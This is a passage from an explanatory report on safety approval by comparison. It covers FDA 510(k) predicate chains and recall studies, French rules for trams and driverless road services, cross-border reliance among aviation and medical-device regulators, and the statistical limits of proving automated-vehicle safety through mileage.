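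Companies also have a commercial reason to extend their own chains. Nordqvist (2026), in *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times*, reports on a study of 239 venture-backed firms whose devices the FDA cleared between 2001 and 2019. Firms that compared their second product with their own earlier device tended to get clearance faster.

### Metal-on-metal hips

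The best-known failure of the route is the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) identified 95 different devices in its ancestry.

According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the FDA cleared the hip in 2008 because three of its features each resembled those of earlier devices, though no earlier device had combined all three. The researchers call this a "split predicate". The chain of comparisons ended at three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued those hips long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

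The FDA had no clinical trial of the ASR XL. Australia's national joint replacement registry showed after nine months that the rate of repeat surgery was high. According to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), a summary from Redberg's university, the rate of repeat surgery for metal-on-metal hips is often at least four times the rate for traditional ones. DePuy recalled the implant in August 2010. By then, about 93,000 patients worldwide had received some type of ASR hip, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences.

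The oldest predicates were unsatisfactory, so equivalence to them was little evidence of safety. The designers also combined features whose separate records gave no information about the combination. Neither error requires a slow build-up of 2 per cent steps, because a chain of comparisons can carry a bad baseline forward and one large step can do as much damage as many small ones.

### What the recall studies found

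Researchers have studied recalls because a single disaster cannot show how often chains cause harm. In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or removes a device that breaks FDA rules. Class I recalls, the most serious kind, are for devices that have a reasonable probability of causing severe injury or death.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covers all 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those 127 devices (44 per cent) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Later devices that used recalled devices as predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched controls (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

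A larger study, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, covered 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. Manufacturers had recalled 11.4 per cent of them by the end of 2020, counting both Class I recalls and the less serious Class II recalls. The 0.8 per cent of devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher than devices whose predicates had none. Citing more predicates was also associated with more recalls, which is consistent with the concern about split predicates.

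The same researchers found that devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls. An increase of one standard deviation in the age of the newest predicate was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points. This counts against the view that old baselines are dangerous in themselves. Faults in an older predicate have had more time to appear, so a manufacturer who still chooses it may be building on a sounder design.

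Zhalechian and colleagues tested whether the FDA could use such patterns before clearance. They trained a model on more than 31,000 submissions, using only what the FDA knew when each one arrived. Given one device that was later recalled and one that was not, the model ranked the recalled device as riskier 78 per cent of the time. The number of predicate recalls, their timing and the age of the predicates were among the most useful predictors. The researchers estimate that using the model to decide clear cases and sending the rest to experts would cut the recall rate by about a third and the FDA's workload by 40 per cent.

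These results support the idea that problems persist along chains. They do not show that devices get a little worse with each generation, because none of the studies compared the safety of successive generations with that of the original. Product type or manufacturer quality may also explain some of the association, since either could cause recalls in both the predicate and its successor, and matching only partly corrects for this.

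### The case for the route

Critics often cite the share of serious recalls that involve 510(k) devices. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports a count by Zuckerman and colleagues, who found that 80 of 113 serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 (71 per cent) involved these devices. Defenders can answer that nearly all devices use the 510(k) route, so most recalls would involve it even if it worked well.

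Recall rates per device look better for 510(k). Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, reviewed 28,556 devices and found that the recall hazard was 2.7 times as high for devices with premarket approval as for 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times as high for high-risk recalls. These results show that a demanding review leaves many faults undiscovered. They don't show that comparison is the safer method, because devices with premarket approval are usually more dangerous to begin with. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls, and that no consistent features would have identified them in advance.

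In some fields, serious recalls are rare. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found Class I recalls for 11 of 3,194 devices cleared through 510(k), or 0.3 per cent. Even researchers who found the link between predicates and recalls want to keep the route. In a University of Minnesota summary, one of them, Karaca-Mandic, credits it with encouraging innovation and competition and recommends more guidance on risky features of submissions.

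The defence is persuasive for minor changes to well-understood devices, where a clinical trial would be expensive and add little evidence. It is much weaker for implants with new combinations of features, because surgeons cannot easily undo a mistake and the harm may take years to appear.

### What the FDA has changed

American law long gave the FDA little power to refuse a bad predicate. According to RAPS, the head of the agency's device centre said in 2012 that it had to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered the device off the market. Most recalls are voluntary, so they did not disqualify a predicate. That year Congress passed provisions that reportedly let the FDA narrow this gap, but in 2023 manufacturers could still use a device with a Class I recall as a predicate.

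In September 2023 the FDA published three draft guidance documents, on predicates, clinical data and implants (Medtech Insight, *FDA Issues Three Draft Guidance Documents*). Progress since then has been slow. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists all three subjects as "under construction", below the agency's two priority lists. The top priorities for fiscal 2027 include AI-enabled devices and surgical robots (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). AI-enabled devices raise the same issue, since nearly all of them reach the US market through 510(k), many with little or no clinical evaluation, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

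Smaller changes are more relevant to drift. The FDA now lets some manufacturers agree on a plan for future changes and then make them without a new submission. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, explains that a competitor using such a device as a predicate must compare its product with the version before those updates. The updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it. A series of updates therefore cannot lower the baseline until the FDA has reviewed the result.

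The FDA has also expanded an option based on performance criteria for certain devices, according to Citeline's *It’s Raining Guidance Docs*. A fixed criterion stays the same when the last product gets worse, so it resists drift better than a predicate does. In June 2026, the agency stopped requiring 510(k) submissions for thirteen low-risk product codes, according to Knobbe Martens' *FDA to Drop 510(k) Requirements for Certain Low-Risk Devices*. That removes a check on those products, though it could free reviewers for harder cases.

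### How far newer rules of the art prevent drift

French law addresses the problem by adding a second baseline, the current rules of the art, which applies whatever reference system a project chooses. STRMTG treats current voluntary standards as the minimum level of safety that a project can adopt without further justification. It also describes equivalence as a duty not to fall below a safety objective set beforehand, so the comparison is tied to that objective rather than to the last system built.

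Suppose that harm rises by 2 per cent per generation, as before, and that a new standard cuts it by 10 per cent every fifth generation. Over five generations, harm changes by a factor of 1.02⁵ × 0.9 ≈ 0.99, so the standards slightly more than cancel the drift. After 20 generations, harm is about 2.5 per cent lower than it was with the original system.

Now suppose the standards cover only half of the original harm. The covered half shrinks slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49 of the original total, but the other half grows from 0.50 to 0.74, so total harm rises by 23 per cent. The French duty protects well against drift in risks that standards committees keep under review, but hardly at all against drift in other risks. Those other risks are likely to include the risks of new technology, which few standards cover.

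The word "justify" can also allow safety to decline, because a project may keep a gap between its reference system and current standards if it can defend the gap. One well-argued exception may be harmless, but a later project can inherit it as part of an accepted reference and add another. Inspectors can prevent this only if they review how exceptions accumulate across projects as well as the project they are assessing.

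French practice has further defences that the FDA lacked in the hip case. The state's inspectors can reject a reference system with a poor safety record, and a project that draws on several references has to examine how the parts work together. A split predicate like the ASR XL would have faced both obstacles. STRMTG prefers recent reference systems, which are closer to current standards, whereas the American finding is that older predicates, which have longer records, go with fewer recalls. A regulator has reason to want both qualities.

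Every few generations, a regulator could check for the remaining drift by comparing new tram lines with a fixed earlier line, using accident rates for each group at risk. Disasters would still be too rare to measure, but a 49 per cent rise in pedestrian casualties would be much easier to detect than a single 2 per cent step.

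## When does one country accept another's safety approval?

Countries accept foreign safety approvals most readily when they trust the assessors, recognise the rules those assessors applied and expect to use the system under similar conditions. Even then, a country may accept the evidence but make its own decision. Approvals by comparison are harder to accept abroad, because a system at least as safe as existing ones in one country may be less safe than those in another.

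### Foreign reference systems in France

A French tram or metro project can use a foreign line as its reference system only if France has no suitable one. STRMTG's guide then allows a reference from another EU country, or from a state that applies equivalent safety rules under an agreement with the EU. It does not provide for references from anywhere else. A builder who wants to copy a metro in a country without such an agreement would normally have to rely on standards or an explicit risk analysis.

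French inspectors readily accept a foreign line as a reference if it meets three conditions:

- the line has had a safety evaluation of the kind that the French decree requires;
- the evaluator was independent by French criteria and had either the French state's approval or accreditation as a qualified body;
- the inspectors recognise the rules and standards that the evaluator used.

The usual conditions for a French reference also apply, including two years of favourable experience. If the line does not meet all three conditions, the inspectors decide case by case. The guide sets no criteria for that decision, so an applicant cannot easily predict the outcome.

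Suppose a French city plans a driverless metro with unusually steep gradients. No French line is comparable, but one in another EU country is, and it has run for four years with a good record. Before that line opened, it was evaluated by an engineering firm that had no part in designing, building or operating it. The firm followed European railway standards, which French inspectors recognise, but for tunnel fires it used a national code they do not know. Only its own government had approved the firm, and it was not accredited as a qualified body.

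The city therefore cannot use the ready route, however thorough the evaluation was. It could give the inspectors the firm's full report, the line's accident records and a comparison of the fire code with French rules, and ask a body with French approval to review the firm's work. If the inspectors agree, France accepts the foreign line only as a reference system. The city must still go through the approach by differences and obtain its own authorisation to run the new metro.

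The requirement for French approval or accreditation favours lines whose assessors already work to French rules. It is still a sensible filter, because inspectors can check an assessor's credentials in minutes but could need months to check the quality of a foreign evaluation. Under the case-by-case route, a good evaluation by an unfamiliar firm can still count.

### Four arrangements between countries

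Regulators in other fields have several ways to avoid repeating each other's work. Some examples come from the *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The aviation example comes from the *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, an agreement between the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

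| Arrangement | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules | Countries apply the same requirements, so one approval is valid in all of them | A medical device with the CE mark can go on sale in all 27 EU countries |
| Mutual recognition | Countries keep their own requirements but accept each other's approvals | Britain accepts some device certificates from Australia's regulator, and Australia accepts some from British bodies |
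| Reliance | A regulator uses a foreign assessment but makes its own decision | Singapore shortens its review of devices that certain foreign regulators have approved |
| Finding of equivalent safety | A regulator decides that a different means gives the same level of safety | The FAA accepts an alternative to what an aircraft standard requires |

An importing country gives up most of its freedom to set requirements under common rules, and gives up the review of individual products under mutual recognition. Under reliance, it keeps both powers and saves only some of the work. IMDRF counts recognition as a type of reliance, but the distinction is useful because only a regulator that makes its own decision can refuse a product that its foreign counterpart has approved.

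A finding of equivalent safety resembles GALE but is narrower, because GALE allows some offsetting across a whole system. The FAA asks whether an alternative provides the same level of safety as the particular standard it replaces, and it allows no offsetting beyond that standard's purpose. Suppose a standard requires a mechanical indicator that a cargo door is locked, and a manufacturer proposes two independent electronic sensors instead. The manufacturer has to show that the sensors are as reliable as the indicator, and cannot use better brakes to compensate for less reliable sensors.

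The French rule on foreign references combines several of these arrangements. It starts from common EU rules, or rules that an agreement treats as equivalent, but French authorities still decide whether the new line may open.

### Common rules for European railways

The EU has gone further for its main railways. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) requires railway companies to follow a common safety method when they make a significant change to the railway system. The European Commission wrote that the lack of a common way to demonstrate safety had been an obstacle to opening the railway market.

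A company can justify a change by comparison with a reference system that meets these conditions:

- experience has shown that its safety is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval in the country where the change will take place;
- its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system;
- its operating conditions are similar;
- its environmental conditions are similar.

The requirement that the reference would still qualify for approval matters most when the reference comes from another country. A signalling system might have thirty years of safe service in one country, but a company cannot use it as a reference in another country that would not approve it today. The French guide is more flexible about old systems, since it lets a project close or justify each gap between the reference and current standards.

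Once a reference system qualifies, the company can treat the risks that the reference covers as acceptable. It can take the safety requirements for the new system from the reference's safety analyses or accident records. If the new system deviates from the reference, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe or add safety measures.

The regulation also bars assessors from calling into question another independent assessor's safety assessment report when they assess the same system, once that system has gone through the common process. To rely on this rule in another country, a company must show that it will use the system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions, and that the original assessment applied equivalent risk acceptance criteria.

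The distinction between "similar" and "same" is sensible and may be deliberate. A company using a reference system will analyse the differences, so similar conditions are enough. When an assessor accepts an existing report, nobody repeats the analysis, so the conditions need to be the same. Otherwise, a system could enter service with a difference that everyone had overlooked.

National authorities also have limited power to reopen an assessment. They may request additional checks or risk analyses only if they can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which the applicant has to show that the system is safe.

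Such a strong rule depends on competent assessors in every country. The regulation requires assessors to be accredited or officially recognised under common criteria, and the EU's railway agency organises peer evaluations among the national bodies that recognise them. If a company does not need its report to be valid abroad, the national authority can agree to relax some criteria, but not those on competence, independence and impartiality. A supplier that hopes to export therefore has a reason to hire a fully qualified assessor from the start.

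Equivalent risk acceptance criteria are harder to secure because countries judge risk differently. According to Bianco and colleagues, British railway companies mostly weigh costs against benefits under ALARP. An Italian decree on tunnels sorts the risk to individuals into three categories and requires further study of the middle one. Italian railway rules have classed an accident with one death as "catastrophic", while EN 50126 called it "critical". Two assessors could therefore agree on how often an accident will happen but not on whether the risk is acceptable.

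The EU has narrowed these differences for purely technical failures by setting common upper limits on failure rates, called harmonised design targets. Another country can therefore accept a report on a relay or a braking computer fairly easily, but a report on a level crossing is harder to transfer because its conclusions depend on how local drivers behave.

### Why equivalence does not travel by itself

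An approval by comparison would not be valid everywhere even if every country measured risk the same way. Suppose a tram has a risk of 3, in some common unit. If comparable trams have a risk of 4 in country A and 2 in country B, regulators who apply the rule correctly will approve the tram in A and reject it in B.

A manufacturer that wants to sell one design in several countries has to meet the strictest reference. If the reference risks are *R*_A, *R*_B and so on, the tram's risk *r* must satisfy

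*r* ≤ min(*R*_A, *R*_B, …).

When there are several types of risk, the manufacturer may have to match the stricter reference on each. In the invented figures below, country A has few collisions and derailments but many pedestrian accidents, while country B has a more even mix.

| | Collective risk | Individual risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A's reference | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Country B's reference | 3 | 3 | 6 |
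| Limit for a tram sold in both, with no offsetting | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If neither country allows offsetting, a tram can pass in both only if its total risk is at most 4, below the 7 and 6 that the two countries already accept, and neither country's existing tram would pass in the other. If both countries look only at the total, a tram with a total risk of 6 passes in both. If both follow the French rule, which lets lower collective risk offset higher individual risk but not the reverse, a tram with a collective risk of 1 and an individual risk of 5 could pass in both.

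The manufacturer could reasonably complain that a tram safer overall than either reference might still fail. A tram with a collective risk of 2 and an individual risk of 3 has a total of 5, but country A would reject it for its collective risk. Country B's regulator can reasonably reply that pedestrians there should not have to accept twice their present risk just because pedestrians in country A already accept that level. The rules on offsetting therefore matter as much to an exporter as the choice of reference.

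The tram's own risk can also change in another country. The figure of 3 is based on particular streets, speeds and drivers. On busier streets the tram's risk might be 5, which would fail even against a reference of 4. A certificate of equivalence alone is therefore of little use to a foreign regulator, who also needs to know the reference system, the estimate for each type of risk and the conditions those estimates are based on.

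### How aviation regulators validate each other's approvals

Aviation avoids part of this problem because regulators assess a new aircraft against written standards, and the American and European standards are similar. A manufacturer first obtains a type certificate, which approves the aircraft's design, from its home regulator (the FAA for Boeing, EASA for Airbus). The importing jurisdiction's regulator then validates the certificate once it is satisfied that the design also meets its own requirements.

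Under their agreement, the FAA and EASA give each other's certification the same validity as their own. How closely the importing regulator looks at a design depends on the project:

- under *acceptance*, it treats the home regulator's approval as sufficient and issues none of its own;
- under *streamlined validation*, it issues its own approval without a technical review;
- under *technical validation*, it examines selected parts of the design.

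The FAA and EASA use streamlined validation for projects classed as "Basic". Each publishes a list of safety emphasis items to help identify projects that need closer attention. EASA classes an American project as non-Basic if it affects certain items on EASA's list for large aeroplanes. EASA has added the use of multicore processors to that list. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Safety Emphasis Items List (SEI)*, last revised in May 2025, serves the same purpose for European designs.

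An earlier version of the FAA and EASA procedures also included new equivalent-safety findings, along with exemptions and special conditions, among the criteria for classifying a project. This was sensible, because a foreign regulator can check plain compliance with a shared standard fairly easily, but a finding that something else is just as safe rests on the home regulator's judgement.

This system requires the two agencies to share a lot of evidence. They have agreed to tell each other about significant changes to their own certification systems, including which tasks they delegate and to whom. Every year each agency audits a sample of the approvals it accepted without review, and it can request the data behind them. The agencies use the audit results to revise their lists of emphasis items and train their staff, but not to question a certificate already issued unless they find an unsafe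 condition or a breach of environmental rules.

The agreement also provides that if the agencies disagree about what a standard means, the interpretation of the agency that issued it prevails. EASA can therefore accept the FAA's evidence without giving up control over European requirements.

All this depends on each agency trusting the other's general competence. That trust saves a lot of work, but one bad certification can cast doubt on everything else that agency has approved.

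### What changed after the Boeing 737 MAX

Before 2018, the FAA and EASA were trying to reduce duplicate reviews. AviTrader (2017), an aviation news outlet, reported that a new revision of the procedures would let them accept more of each other's approvals without technical involvement. In a joint roadmap, the two agencies said their ultimate goal was for the importing regulator to accept the home regulator's certification requirements with "no additional technical conditions".

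Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to American Machinist's *FAA Implementing New Jet Certification Standards*, investigators concluded that MCAS, an automated flight-control system, prevented the crews from regaining manual control. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017 under a programme that let Boeing employees do some of the monitoring instead of FAA officials. European airlines were already flying the MAX by the time of the crashes, so validation abroad had not prevented the problem either. A regulator that relies on a foreign approval also relies on everyone the foreign regulator has delegated work to.

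EASA independently assessed the 737 MAX's safety before letting it return to service. It required the same modifications as the FAA, according to AVweb's *EASA Approves 737 MAX Return To Service*. But it also found "several systemic issues" in Boeing's design processes and concluded that the problems behind MCAS were "not an isolated case", FlightGlobal reports. Boeing revised its safety assessment process for the next model, the 737-10 (MAX 10). Broderick's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* reports that EASA also successfully pushed for further safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

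In 2021 EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told a committee of the European Parliament that the agency intended to build its own safety assessments. AIN's *Dickson* (2021) reports that two members of the US Congress objected to EASA taking "a more independent role" and asked the US transport secretary to confirm that EASA's plans did not violate the bilateral agreement. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, replied that the FAA was monitoring EASA's approach closely.

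Under the formal procedures, US and EU regulators should still rely on each other's certification systems as much as possible. The current revision took effect in November 2023 and was amended in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page. The agencies also record the hours and test flights they spend validating each other's more complex projects, with the aim of reducing both. The larger change is that foreign regulators now look more closely at aircraft that worry them, particularly later versions of the MAX.

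US legislation passed in 2020 also led to new FAA standards that require manufacturers to disclose certain safety-critical data to the agency. This can help foreign regulators too, because the FAA can share only the data it has received.

The Boeing 737 MAX 10 is the latest test of the system. The FAA certified it in October 2026, which triggered new safety requirements across the MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). At the start of December, Canadian and European regulators had still not finished validating it. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reports that Transport Canada had been conducting its own flight tests. The regulator expected to finish in early 2027 if the aircraft met all Canadian requirements. The design already included safety features that Transport Canada had demanded.

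A second look at an airliner that may carry passengers for decades is worth a delay of a few months. But repeating the review of every minor change to a seat or a radio would occupy experts who could be examining flight controls. This favors selective review over reassessing everything.

### Reliance among medical device regulators

Medical device regulators oversee many more products than aviation regulators do, and many have too few staff to assess each one fully. IMDRF wrote its playbook to help them use the work of trusted regulators elsewhere. A regulator that relies on this work is still responsible for its own decision.

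Unlike aircraft validation, reliance on another country's approval of a medical device can be one-sided. A small country can use a larger regulator's published decisions without a formal agreement, and the larger regulator does not have to do anything in return. Australia, for example, lists in law the foreign regulators whose decisions can support an application. Its own regulator can still audit applications, and every device must meet Australian safety requirements.

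A regulator first has to know what the foreign approval covers. IMDRF gives the example of a regulator with four risk classes that wants to rely on one with three. When the first regulator compares the classes, it finds that the other exempts low-risk devices from registration. Those devices can be sold legally abroad without any regulator having assessed them, so the first regulator limits its reliance to moderate- and high-risk devices.

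The device must also be the one that the foreign regulator assessed. Brazil requires it to be "essentially identical" in its technical specifications, intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process and study results. This is much stricter than the French approach by differences, but it suits mass-produced devices sold unchanged in many countries.

A regulator that accepts a foreign approval must keep receiving evidence about the device, because the foreign regulator may later restrict or recall it, or the manufacturer may change its design. IMDRF advises regulators to decide how they will learn about such events and whether a device withdrawn abroad remains eligible. This guards against a weakness of the American 510(k) route, which has let manufacturers use recalled devices as predicates.

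Regulators can often find what they need in public databases or ask the manufacturer for it. For confidential material, such as audit reports, they may need an agreement with the foreign regulator and sometimes the manufacturer's permission. Regulators can also produce evidence together. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer can meet the requirements of several regulators, who jointly oversee the organisations that do the audits.

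In its playbook, IMDRF suggests building trust gradually, by observing another regulator's work or taking part in joint assessments. A regulator might begin by accepting foreign audit results and move on to full approvals later. IMDRF also suggests considering how many other trusted regulators already rely on a potential partner. Their reliance is weaker evidence than direct observation, since they may have been copying each other.

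Chains of reliance can produce a cross-border version of predicate creep. Suppose country A fully reviews a device, country B relies on A's review and country C relies on B's decision. The device now has three approvals, but only A has fully reviewed it. If B overlooks a small difference between the device it approves and the one A reviewed, and C overlooks another, the device on sale in C could differ from the original by more than any of the three would knowingly accept.

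IMDRF gives regulators a way to prevent this by specifying whether the foreign decision must have come from a full review. Country C could insist on A's original assessment and compare the device it is reviewing directly with the one A examined. It would also need to know how A reached its decision, because if A had cleared the device through a route like 510(k), even the original review might rest on a long chain of earlier comparisons.

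## How is the principle applied to automated driving?

France applies GALE to driverless shuttles, buses, taxis and lorries. Their software learns much of its driving from data, so engineers cannot predict from the design alone how it will behave on every street. For the first of these systems, there was also no earlier driverless service to compare them with. French guidance therefore uses human driving as the baseline, measured in accidents per kilometre, and sets a target of about a fifth of the human rate.

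### What French law requires

Article R. 3152-2 of the French transport code repeats most of the rule for trams and metros and adds one factor to the comparison, the reasonably foreseeable traffic conditions on the route or in the zone. If no comparable system exists, the applicant may establish the level of safety through a specific safety study.

The article covers transport services on predefined routes or in predefined zones, so it excludes private cars that drive themselves wherever their owners like. STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), which sets out the general method, treats the vehicles, the remote-control equipment, the route and the operating and maintenance rules as one system. The vehicles need type approval first, but type approval does not assess the hazards of a particular route, such as a blind junction. As with tram layouts, STRMTG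 sees little point in looking for a comparable route. A separate guide, STRMTG's *Description et analyse de sécurité des parcours prédéfinis pour les STRA* (2024), explains how to analyse the route. A developer can study the technical system on a generic route first, and the project team then checks that the assumptions hold on the real one.

### What counts as the reference

STRMTG ranks the means of proof as it does for trams, with detailed risk analysis as the fallback. The same conditions for a reference system also apply, including two years of favourable operation, so the reference must itself be an automated road transport system. If a foreign system lacks the usual credentials, the independent assessor decides whether to accept it, whereas for trams the state's inspectors decide.

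A bus line with human drivers therefore cannot be the reference system, although it can be the reference for shared components such as doors. Until more driverless services have a two-year record, many projects will need the detailed analysis. A project may also choose that analysis even when a reference exists.

STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) explains the detailed analysis, which is done one hazard at a time. Sometimes a single standard from another field is enough. For example, the UN's bus regulation could cover the risk of slipping on the floor. A fire on board is harder to cover, because bus rules don't specify who will help the passengers when there is no driver. Standards for driverless metros partly address this, but STRMTG requires an explicit analysis of the hazard once a project has to combine several standards. For collisions,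 that analysis starts from a numerical target based on human driving.

### How human driving becomes a target

STRMTG publishes indicative accident rates from French records for 2015 to 2019, then corrects them twice. The table gives accidents per billion vehicle-kilometres, with the targets worked out from its figures.

| Road or service | Fatal, recorded | Fatal, target | Non-fatal injury, recorded | Non-fatal injury, target |
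|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways and similar roads | 1.89 | 0.38 | 38.9 | 22.6 |
| National roads | 7.92 | 1.58 | 91.8 | 62.4 |
| Other roads | 6.31 | 1.26 | 107 | 72.8 |
| Urban public transport | 28.4 | 5.68 | 577 | 115 |

The first correction accounts for non-fatal accidents missing from police records. It multiplies the non-fatal rate by 2.9 on motorways and 3.4 on other roads, and leaves the rate for urban public transport unchanged. The second correction multiplies every rate by 0.2. The non-fatal target for national roads is therefore 91.8 × 3.4 × 0.2 ≈ 62.4.

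STRMTG gives two reasons for the factor of 0.2, which makes the rule much stricter than equivalence with existing traffic. The reference should be a competent and careful driver, as in the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems, and the target should also reflect the EU's medium-term goal of fewer road casualties. The first reason relies on an estimate of how well a good driver performs, while the second is a policy decision to demand more. The guide does not state how much each contributes. If the EU's aim of halving road deaths by 2030 accounted for a factor of 0.5, careful driving would account for 0.4, but that split is a guess.

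Designers may combine the rates to fit their mix of roads, or use other accident data if they can show that the data are recognised, representative and better suited to the service. They may also add a margin for the novelty of the system. The target for fatal accidents is 4.5 times as high for urban public transport as for "other roads", so a driverless minibus and a driverless taxi on the same street could face very different limits. Buses spend more of their time among pedestrians and carry more people per kilometre, which justifies some of the difference, but an assessor should be suspicious if a designer claims the bus rate for a small vehicle.

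The team then lowers the target for the electronics and software by subtracting the share of accidents with other origins, such as mechanical failures, mistakes by operating staff, and collisions that even a careful driver could not have avoided (for example, being hit from behind at a red light). If these accidents made up a quarter of the total, the urban target of 5.68 would fall to 4.26. Experts estimate the share at first and have to check it later against experience in service. If their estimate is too low, the target for the software will be too lenient.

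The figures probably date from the second edition of STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA*, published in October 2024. The first edition (2022) left numerical targets to later versions and did not explain how to divide a target among the vehicle's functions. For the third edition, published in November 2025, the version history lists only the addition of freight. The general method guide, first issued in 2021, also began covering freight in 2025. The freight rules do not cover loading and unloading, and French law bans dangerous goods from automated lorries.

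### From a target to a red light

To apply the target, engineers work backwards from each type of accident to its possible causes, and forwards from each function of the system to what could happen if it went wrong. They then estimate how often each hazardous situation arises and how likely it is to end in an accident. Writing *h*ᵢ for the rate of situation *i* and *p*ᵢ for the probability that it leads to an accident, the requirement is

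*h*₁*p*₁ + *h*₂*p*₂ + … ≤ target.

The probability *p* is the product of two factors. One is exposure, the chance that the circumstances needed for an accident are present. The other is the chance that the people involved fail to avoid it.

In an example from STRMTG, a driverless car enters a junction on red while another vehicle has a green light. The guide estimates that such encounters make up 1 to 10 per cent of driving time, which it scores as an exposure of 0.1. The other driver has little chance of reacting, which is scored as 1. Multiplying the two gives *p* = 0.1. Suppose a project allots this situation 0.568 fatal accidents per billion kilometres, a tenth of the urban target. The vehicle may then run a red light at most 5.68 times per billion kilometres, or about once every 176 million kilometres. The team divides this allowance among the required functions, such as detecting the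 light, planning the path and braking.

Each function's share has to cover both *failures*, in which a part stops working, and *functional insufficiencies*, in which every part works as designed but the system still misjudges the situation. For example, an intact camera may supply a clear image in which the software takes a red light for a tail lamp. Much of the risk from machine learning comes from functional insufficiencies. STRMTG concedes that a "rate" of functional insufficiency is only a convenient way of speaking. It asks for analyses and tests under ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of a vehicle's intended functions, with effort proportionate to the target.

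For hazards that persist, the guide sets exposure at 1, because the vehicle will eventually meet the circumstances that make them dangerous. If the software had a lasting weakness in recognising red lights, its allowance would be ten times smaller, at one error in about 1.8 billion kilometres. This rule is sound for learned software, whose mistakes can recur whenever similar conditions do, but it does not help anyone measure how often errors arise from a weakness they have not yet found.

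There is no usable accident data for some hazards, such as a burning car at the roadside that the shuttle fails to recognise as a danger. The team then uses a matrix to sort risks into acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable. It may leave a risk at "tolerable" only if reducing it further would call the whole system into question, and the operator must monitor that risk in service.

### Which offsets are allowed

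The general rules on offsetting are the same as for trams, and they exclude safety gains from travellers who switch to the new service. But STRMTG does not repeat the ban on accepting more collective risk in exchange for less individual risk. Instead, it asks that trade-offs take account of how acceptable society finds certain types of accident. This gives assessors more discretion and makes the outcome less certain for applicants.

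The numerical targets also restrict trade-offs by setting separate limits for fatal and non-fatal accidents, so a fleet cannot offset more fatal accidents with fewer non-fatal ones. But a crash that kills twenty people counts as one fatal accident, the same as a crash that kills one. STRMTG therefore requires a special analysis of situations that could kill more than about ten people, such as a large bus on fire in a long tunnel or a collision with a train at a level crossing.

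Good average safety does not justify a dangerous location either. If the vehicle is not safe enough at one junction, the project may have to change the layout there. It can also stop the service in weather that the system handles badly.

Hard braking prevents collisions but throws standing passengers to the floor. STRMTG warns that a standard limiting deceleration to protect passengers could be incompatible with the measures against collisions. A project has to settle this conflict for the whole vehicle, and its choice determines whether passengers or pedestrians bear more of the remaining risk.

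### Why road mileage cannot settle the matter

The obvious test would be to drive the system until its record proves that it meets the target. Suppose that fatal accidents occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per kilometre. The probability of none in *n* kilometres is e^(−*rn*). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no worse than *r*, the fleet has to drive far enough for this probability to fall to 5 per cent:

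e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*.

If the limit were, for illustration, 5 deaths per billion kilometres, each in a separate accident, the fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁹) = 600 million kilometres without a death. A hundred shuttles that each cover 50,000 kilometres a year would take 120 years to drive that far. The French target for urban public transport requires about 530 million kilometres, and the motorway target requires almost 8 billion.

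A fleet that is safer than the limit can easily fail this test. If its true rate is half the limit, it would average 1.5 fatal accidents in 600 million kilometres and have only a 22 per cent chance of having none (e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22). Even a fleet with a rate one-tenth of the limit has a one-in-four chance of at least one. After a single fatal accident, the distance needed rises to about 4.7/*r*, or 950 million kilometres.

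Software updates make the problem worse, because a driving record strictly applies only to the software version that produced it. A developer who wants to count kilometres driven with an earlier version has to show that the update changed nothing relevant, which amounts to an approach by differences for software.

TRL, a British transport research organisation, similarly concludes that early fleets will cover too few miles for a direct comparison of their rates of risky events with those of conventional vehicles. It proposes splitting the data by factors that affect risk, such as operating conditions. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves even less data in each group.

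### What engineers use instead

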